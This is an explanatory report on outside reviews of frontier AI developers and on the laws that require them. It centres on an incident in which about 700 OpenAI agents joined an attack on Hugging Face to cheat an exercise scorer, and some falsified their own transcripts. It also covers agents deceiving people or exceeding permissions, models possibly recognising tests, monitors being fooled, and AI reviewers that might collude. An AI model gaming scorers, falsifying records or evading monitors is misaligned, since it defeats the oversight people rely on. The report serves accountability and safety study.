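The reviewers received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for the data they wanted. They also could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing that model too.

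Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the reviewers had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages. People checked samples of this work but often had to rely on the agents' judgement. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and the reviewers did not notice for some time.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves running on Sol. The reviewers saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

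### What the extra visits changed

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts it had selected, then about 200 more. After the first visit, the reviewers told OpenAI they could not draw confident conclusions.

On the second visit, the reviewers tested how complete the data was by picking messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack in their sample. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

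OpenAI then collected a much fuller dataset with a simple search. On the third visit, the reviewers sampled 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had sent them and six more to a likely sender. Because only one message in the sample had no identified sender, agents outside the dataset wrote at most about 5% of the messages, with 95% confidence.

The reviewers also learned on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which were the investigation's main evidence. They found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the examples they found were small and obvious, but they cannot rule out subtler ones. They would have missed the falsification if the investigation had ended after two days.

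### Limits on the questions and the text

OpenAI set the period under investigation, from June 26 to July 13. OpenAI says that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that they continued to compromise its systems after July 13, but the reviewers could not investigate the earlier or later activity.

Several broader questions were also out of scope:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
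- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the security breach went
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

Someone who wanted to know whether such an attack could happen again would need answers to most of these.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The reviewers' private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public one, so the reviewers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

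The company also commented on drafts, and the reviewers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They admit in a footnote that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They say they still stand by their conclusions on the questions in scope.

### What it added to OpenAI's account

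OpenAI published its own report the same day, based partly on the investigation. The reviewers had not seen the report in advance, and checking its claims was out of scope, so their work does not confirm what OpenAI wrote.

The outside reviewers probably helped most by checking the data. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts left out most of the activity, and the company assembled a nearly complete set after the reviewers measured how much was missing.

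The investigation also gave the public an outside account of why the agents behaved as they did. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and found that 97 were seeking access to ExploitGym's automatic scorer, or information about it, to cheat on their exercises. Many of these exercises were impossible to solve as intended. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

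On timing, OpenAI's own account covers more, because it includes events before and after the period that the reviewers could study.

### Whether it was independent

Critics argued that the review would not count as an independent investigation in any other industry. OpenAI set the dates, had to approve the questions, supplied the data and could cut parts of the text. It could also decline to invite the same reviewers back. Some critics praised the reviewers' work but objected that OpenAI was getting credit for independent scrutiny while keeping control it should have given up. One proposed an investigator with the access and editorial freedom of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

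Wijk and colleagues, who took no payment, stress that OpenAI was open with them, shared more data when they asked, and brought them in while its own investigation was still under way. They consider this a strong precedent.

The published findings support the reviewers to some extent. A company with complete control is unlikely to have publicised that hundreds of its agents had joined an attack, or that none had tried to warn anyone. But the critics mainly object to what the reviewers could not ask, and standing by the answers to seven questions does not address that objection. Readers also cannot tell which judgement calls the reviewers would have made differently if they had not needed OpenAI's goodwill.

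### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR had published a broader assessment, its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the assessment drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and on private information about how the companies used them. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

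METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The evidence included benchmarks, open-ended challenges and incidents the companies had reported privately. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain lasting power.

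A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving AI to test the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but had planned the attacks in private notes. The monitors would have caught these plans almost immediately if they could have read them. An AI model usually has to write out its reasoning to do something this difficult, so METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat.

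Evaluators can repeat this kind of assessment at regular intervals instead of waiting for a new model's release.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic wrote a report arguing that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, and asked METR to review the argument. Anthropic defines sabotage as autonomous action by an AI that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe.

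METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes a process that began on February 11 and took about three weeks. Anthropic shared the unredacted report and a draft of its own internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. It also revised the report in response to METR's first draft, which led METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones.

METR agreed with the overall conclusion but had two major objections to the evidence. The model might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests, and Anthropic had done little to establish the upper limit of what the model could do. METR was "uncertain" about a key claim, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad intentions from Anthropic's tests.

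A staff survey shows how weak the evidence on abilities is. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR pointed out that five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers when Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

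METR found the original answers in the model's system card, so a careful outsider could have made the same objection. It also wrote that the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions, and that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Private access seems to have changed METR's overall view very little in this case.

An earlier review is a clearer example of private questions changing a company's report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about its model training. One concerned whether training had put pressure on a model's written reasoning, which could teach the model to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated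 further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one.

Under the terms of the 2026 review, Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication. It used neither power to change METR's conclusions, although METR reworded one minor point that revealed too much about the model's training. METR hopes to limit companies to redactions in future reviews.

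| | Review of Anthropic's sabotage report | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 poses little risk of sabotage | Risk of rogue deployments at four developers | Seven questions about agents' behaviour in an 18-day period |
| Access | Unredacted report and answers to questions | Most capable internal models and private information about their use | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and nine researchers, but not the main model |
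| Time | About three weeks | Published in May 2026; included weeks of work inside Anthropic | Six days on site over three visits |
| Payment | METR's standard policy is to take no fee | METR's standard policy is to take no fee | No fee; about $400,000 in free model use |
| Control of the text | Anthropic could redact or veto | Terms not given in METR's progress report | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
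| Result | Risk very low but not negligible; two major objections to the evidence | Small rogue deployments plausible; large hidden ones beyond the agents' ability | About 700 agents joined the attack; no sign that any tried to alert a human |

### Four levels of assurance

"Independently reviewed" could describe anything from a week of testing to years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

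| Level | Time | Access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model and some private information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, internal records and interviews with staff in several departments | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
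| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several separate teams, with surprise inspections and hardware checks | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor at AAL-1 takes most of the developer's statements on trust. At AAL-2, it relies mainly on evidence it has gathered, for example by repeating some of the developer's tests. AAL-3 requires someone other than the developer to pay for the audit. AAL-4 might one day help rival countries verify an agreement on AI. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly in 2027 if investment began soon.

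By these definitions, METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report is at AAL-1. METR saw some documents that belong to AAL-2, but it mostly assessed evidence that Anthropic had produced and did not repeat the company's tests.

The Hugging Face investigation is harder to grade because the levels describe audits of systems and companies rather than investigations of single incidents. Its reviewers worked from raw evidence, as at AAL-2, but they had only six days on site and a narrow set of questions. They could conclude little about OpenAI as a whole, so AAL-1 is the fairer grade.

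The Frontier Risk Report comes closest to AAL-2. It covered internal models and monitoring, and METR tested one company's safeguards from the inside. But AAL-2 also includes checks on internal records and on how companies make decisions in practice, and METR's summary describes neither.

None of the three gave METR the authority to examine whatever it liked, which AAL-3 requires. The embedded-evaluator agreements of late 2026 may allow longer engagements.

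### Who pays the evaluators

METR relies on donations and normally refuses payment from developers for this kind of assessment. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but a developer that dislikes a report can still deny METR access to its next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings to protect their access. The footnote by Wijk and colleagues shows that even evaluators who take no fee face this pressure.

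Free model use creates a smaller conflict of interest than a fee, since reviewers can't pay salaries with it, but the amounts are large. The $400,000 of free model use that METR used at OpenAI would cover the estimated cost of an AAL-1 audit. A developer that supplies the computing also influences how thoroughly reviewers can search. OpenAI first let the reviewers process 40 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute, and raised the limit to 400 million by the third visit. Under the original limit, they would have had to search less or take longer.

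If evaluators charge developers, they may depend heavily on a few clients, because there are not many frontier developers. In other fields, a common warning threshold is 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees coming from one client. An evaluator with five clients paying equal fees would exceed that, getting 20% from each.

A central fund like the one that paid Gujarat's auditors would weaken this dependence. If developers financed it with a levy of 0.01% of revenue, a company with $10 billion in revenue would contribute $1 million, roughly the price of the cheapest AAL-2 audit. But an industry-controlled fund might still favour lenient evaluators.

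Another option is to let each developer pay for its own audit but not choose the auditor. Auditors would then gain no business by being lenient, provided the fee was fixed in advance and the developer owed it whatever the result. The Gujarat experiment did not test this option on its own.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers pay for reviews, since insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. This would work best for losses that insurers cover, which may exclude the largest catastrophes. They do not recommend any one payment model, because there is too little evidence, but they want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

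### The danger of false credibility

A weak review can do harm if it makes a company look safer than anyone has shown it to be. A customer or legislator may hear that METR agreed with Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.6 without hearing that METR doubted some of the evidence. If a limited review satisfies people who would otherwise have demanded a thorough one, the company may end up facing less scrutiny than before.

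A veto over publication makes this worse, because a company could publish the favourable reviews and suppress the others. Anthropic reduced the problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way. If the review had not been published, readers could have suspected that it was unfavourable, much as buyers in Milgrom's model assume the worst when a salesman stays silent about a product's quality.

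METR is also unusually frank about the limits of its reports. Most of the critics' complaints about the Hugging Face investigation rest on facts that the reviewers published. Some of the reviews led Anthropic to correct a claim about its training and OpenAI to supply data it had not originally provided. METR still criticised Anthropic after the sabotage reviews. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that the company's argument did not account for how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

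Supporters of early reviews see them as practice for reviewing more dangerous models. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* found the 2025 conclusion unsurprising but called the report "a big deal as a matter of precedent". The precedent is valuable if later reviews become more demanding, but the terms of today's reviews could become the accepted standard, as Casper and colleagues fear will happen with black-box audits.

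As with tests of models, the objection is strongest when the result is reassuring. The findings of the Hugging Face investigation were mainly bad news, and its narrow scope does not make them less credible. Any summary that announces a finding of low risk should also include the assurance level and the company's powers over the text.

### What a few voluntary reviews can show

These cases show that outsiders can work with a frontier developer's internal material and publish serious criticism, which a company could previously have argued was impractical. They also show that outsiders' questions can expose errors and gaps the company had missed.

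The completed reviews cannot show how often this happens. METR conducted or led all of them, so the results may depend heavily on its skill and its relationships with the companies. Every developer had agreed to take part, and one with more to hide might have refused. No one knows what the reviewers overlooked.

OpenAI could test some of this with little effort by giving a second team the same transcripts, with AI tools from a different company, and seeing whether it reached the same conclusions. In March, METR had advised Anthropic to use several different AI models for important reviews, because one model might miss something or collude with the system under review. But at OpenAI, METR's investigators relied on two versions of GPT-5.6.

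## What laws and agreements require

METR's reviews all depended on the developers' consent. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have now passed laws that require some disclosure, and Illinois will also require outside audits from 2028. The US federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary agreements.

### California's template

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the law took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

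The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

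SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights and manages the risks of internal use. The law doesn't name any test that a model must take. A developer could probably meet the requirement on outside evaluators by describing a very small role for them.

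When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve this purpose. A model used only by the company's own staff does not count as released, so the company does not have to publish a report on it. Instead, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

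### How the laws differ

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy California's main definitions almost word for word. Both take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois does not require audits or a published framework until 2028.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, has such risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice details one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act.

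| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Developers of models with systemic risk; no revenue threshold |
| Required tests | Those in the developer's own framework | Same | Same | Model evaluations, including adversarial testing |
| Outside checks | Developer describes its use of them | Same | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions |
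| Published | Framework; summaries of risk assessments at release | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training content; under the code, summaries of the framework and model reports where needed to address risk |
| Regulator only | Incident reports; assessments of internal use | Same | Same | Incident reports; full framework and model reports under the code |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
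| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who manage the risk of critical incidents | No section on whistleblowers | Similar to California | EU whistleblower directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| May be withheld from the public | Trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Same | Same | Trade secrets and sensitive security details |

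In all three states, a developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must keep the unredacted version for five years. The developer initially decides what counts as a trade secret.

The penalties differ far more than the duties. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the largest fine for a first violation in any of the three states is $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue. The EU's maximum would be $600 million. A $1 million fine does not by itself deter a company that saves more than that by breaking the rule, even if the company is certain to be caught. Bad publicity may worry a developer more than the fine.

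### The Illinois audit

From 2028, Illinois SB 315 requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must also assess the company's internal controls. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as part of a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

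A company with an undemanding framework could pass the audit easily, because the audit doesn't test whether a model is safe. But the section that the auditor has to check also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who took this seriously would have to compare the company's public claims with evidence about its models. The duty to report incidents falls outside that section, so the auditor doesn't have to check it.

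The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the full versions of redacted documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. But an Illinois developer still chooses its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, and can hire a different one the next year, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

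Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary. The act entitles the state's emergency agency and attorney general only to a redacted copy too. Another clause makes any full version they hold confidential, so legislators evidently expected officials to see one sometimes. But the act gives them no clear right to demand it.

### Who can speak up

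California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing or silencing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass the reports to officers and directors at least every quarter. An executive accused of wrongdoing does not receive the reports about it.

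This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who found a problem would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws, as would anyone in New York. The California and Illinois rules cover reports to managers and government authorities, but not to journalists.

In California, once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished them anyway. This protection could matter a great deal, given how many of Boeing's safety representatives reported undue pressure.

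### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its terms. Each company commits to four layers of control:

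1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, and that stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

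Unlike SB 53, the accord commits every signatory to an outside check. It also covers training, which many proposals for pre-release testing leave out. But its four layers don't require companies to publish the evaluator's findings or report incidents, and a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies no common auditor or testing method. One company could therefore commission months of work inside its offices while another commissions a short review of documents, and both could say they had complied.

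Dario Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". Its text allows that laws or regulations might later make the commitments compulsory.

Government testing of models before release is also voluntary. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes an order of June 2, 2026 under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models. If the framework stays unpublished, outsiders will be unable to judge how demanding the tests are.

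### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with Democratic cosponsors on July 23, 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would create national requirements for model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size.

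Private, government-licensed "independent verification organizations" would conduct the audits. An earlier discussion draft required audits twice a year for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable, which would give auditors a reason to be strict that Illinois's law does not provide.

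The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, and its sponsors planned to "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Labour unions and consumer groups opposed it. The effect on safety would depend on what replaced the state laws. Illinois has tried to prevent a weaker replacement by accepting compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if that law requires audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. But Congress could override that condition.

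In mid-September, the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing. Obernolte hoped to get one in November and called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### What the federal task force wants reported

After AI agents broke into outside systems in a series of incidents, the White House's task force on AI declared in October that companies had a national security duty to report and fix such incidents. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the announcement did not specify how anyone would monitor compliance or what would happen to a company that did not report an incident. The announcement is therefore closer to a public demand than to a legal rule like California's.

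On November 12, Trump's AI task force discussed progress on national standards for incident reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. CNA also reports that AI companies had often disclosed break-ins weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

Anthropic told the State Department that a test model had submitted 19 visa applications through a public form in August, and one more in May. The department did not process any of them. Aviation's confidential reporting system collects near misses like this, but no American law clearly requires AI developers to report them.

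### Would the law have required a public report on Hugging Face?

Goyal and colleagues write that OpenAI had no legal duty to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, because SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" so narrowly. The law has four categories:

- **Access to weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury. The attack injured nobody.
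- **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk becomes a reality. An autonomous cyberattack is the right kind of event, but this one came nowhere near 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.
- **Loss of control.** This also counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception of the developer.** A model uses deception to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

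The last category is the only one that might apply. Goyal and colleagues summarise it as covering behaviour "outside of an evaluation", but the text exempts only evaluations designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, not whether they would deceive the company, and dozens of agents falsified parts of their own transcripts. A regulator could argue that this was deception the test had not been designed to elicit. OpenAI could reply that the falsifications were small and obvious and did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Goyal and colleagues are probably right about the outcome, but it is less certain under the text than their summary suggests.

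Legislators deliberately narrowed the definition, limiting some categories of incident to those that cause harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. This spares companies from reporting trivial events, but the state may not learn of a serious warning sign until someone gets hurt.

If the incident had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to tell California within 15 days, but the report would not have been public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The public gets only an annual summary with anonymised, combined figures, and the first is due on January 1, 2027. Readers would still have depended on the account OpenAI chose to publish in August.

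The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition and were not yet in force. The EU's code fits better because it calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. It is less clear how the code applies to an unreleased model under test, although some of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Any report would have gone to the EU's AI Office, not to the public.

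A rival federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would probably have covered the attack if the government had designated the models involved. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would have to report events such as a model's attempt to evade human oversight within seven days, even if no one was harmed. The reports would go to the Department of Commerce.

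None of these rules would clearly have required a public report on the incident. The closest is SB 53's duty to summarise risk assessments at the next release. OpenAI might have mentioned the attack in that summary if it had considered it relevant. New York could go further without passing another law, because the RAISE Act lets its regulator consider new publication requirements, including requirements to publish information after an incident.

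### Enforcement so far

There has been little enforcement to evaluate so far. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, the other two state laws have not taken effect, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026.

An early dispute shows how hard SB 53 may be to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Because the law holds companies to their own frameworks, vague wording is legally safer for them than precise wording. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

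### Are the rules too costly or too early?

The texts of the three state laws mostly support the view in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that they are largely harmonised and amount to a national standard. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours and passes the Illinois audit will have done most of what the other two states require. Opponents of state laws complain that companies face different rules in every state. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork", and note that Illinois acted despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. The opponents' complaint would become stronger if later states wrote different definitions.

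The audits look affordable for the companies that must buy them. Brundage and colleagues put the starting price of a moderately thorough audit at $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold. That figure excludes the company's staff time, which may cost more than the auditor, and any delay to a release.

The revenue threshold is meant to avoid overburdening startups, as the California State Assembly explained in July 2025, when the bill set it at $100 million. Legislators later raised it to $500 million. But a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell could train a very dangerous model and stay below the threshold. It would have to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about any model it released, but it would not need a safety framework. The civil penalties in all three state laws also apply only to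 large developers. A threshold based on spending as well as revenue, like the one Anthropic has proposed, would close much of this gap.

Lawmakers may also fix standards before anyone knows which tests work. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but auditors of frontier AI have no long-established standards. Waiting until 2028 gives them some time to develop these. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, argues that the FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by setting a single goal, adequately mitigating catastrophic risk, and letting competing verifiers improve their methods. Fathom also wants the government to be able to act earlier, before a catastrophe is imminent. Competition could also reward the most lenient verifier, so the outcome depends heavily on how readily the government would revoke a licence.

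The state laws avoid setting standards too early by letting each developer write its own, but this makes box-ticking more likely. An auditor can confirm that a company held every meeting and ran every test in its framework without judging whether the tests were any good. Under Stelling and colleagues' scoring, even a framework that combined the best parts of 12 published ones would earn only about half the marks. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 a "foundational but limited" regime and questions whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk.

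Defenders of SB 53 see its modesty as an advantage. Brookings, a think tank, presents the law as a first step that builds evidence for later regulation. But the most useful evidence, the incident reports and assessments of internal use, goes to state officials and stays confidential. The argument therefore depends on those officials having the expertise to interpret it and the willingness to act on it. California's first annual reports, due in January 2027, will give some indication of both, but the reports may contain very little if companies have had few incidents that meet the definition.

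## Commercial secrecy and control over what evaluators publish

California, New York and Illinois let developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. American law defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The EU's definition is similar. A trade secret can last as long as nobody reveals it, but the law doesn't stop a rival from discovering the same thing independently.

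A frontier developer's most valuable secrets include:

- its training methods, such as which tasks a model practises and how the developer rewards it
- the data it has collected, bought or generated
- the design of its models, which engineers call the architecture
- the raw reasoning text that a model writes while it works on a problem.

Raw reasoning text is sensitive because a rival can train its own model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

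### Why developers fear leaks

Suppose a developer tries 50 changes to its training method and finds that two of them work. A rival that learns which two can skip the other 48 experiments, even without seeing any code or data. An evaluator could pass on such a secret from memory, and rival developers have reason to recruit people skilled enough to evaluate frontier models. The first developer could sue, but it would have to show that the rival hadn't found the method by itself, and the rival's engineers would still know the method even if the lawsuit succeeded.

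In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both feared leaks of this kind from embedded evaluators. The companies and evaluators were discussing whether company employees should watch the evaluators at work, and whether to bar evaluators from being embedded at one developer while working at another.

Leaks could also make AI more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading developer takes fewer precautions when the runner-up is close behind, so a leak that narrows the gap raises the risk of disaster.

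### When the secret is also the evidence

A training method can be commercially valuable and also explain why a model learned to cheat. Raw reasoning text can help a rival, but the Hugging Face investigators also used it to learn what the agents were trying to do.

Anthropic's redactions from a METR study show how serious this overlap can be. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that they depended on redacted material. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* recounts METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving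 its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was consistent with that figure, but also with much lower ones, such as 1.3.

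In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference matters because Anthropic's warning system depends on such judgements.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. This is a good reason to hide the cause of the speed-up but a weaker one to hide its size, because a figure such as 1.97 wouldn't tell rivals how to catch up, though it might make them hurry.

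Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had already argued that an evaluator's verdict is a poor substitute for public evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that the study of how humans might lose control of AI has no settled methods, so researchers cannot develop good standards if they must rely on judgements they can't examine.

### The September pledges

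On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with ongoing, "employee-like" access. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models.

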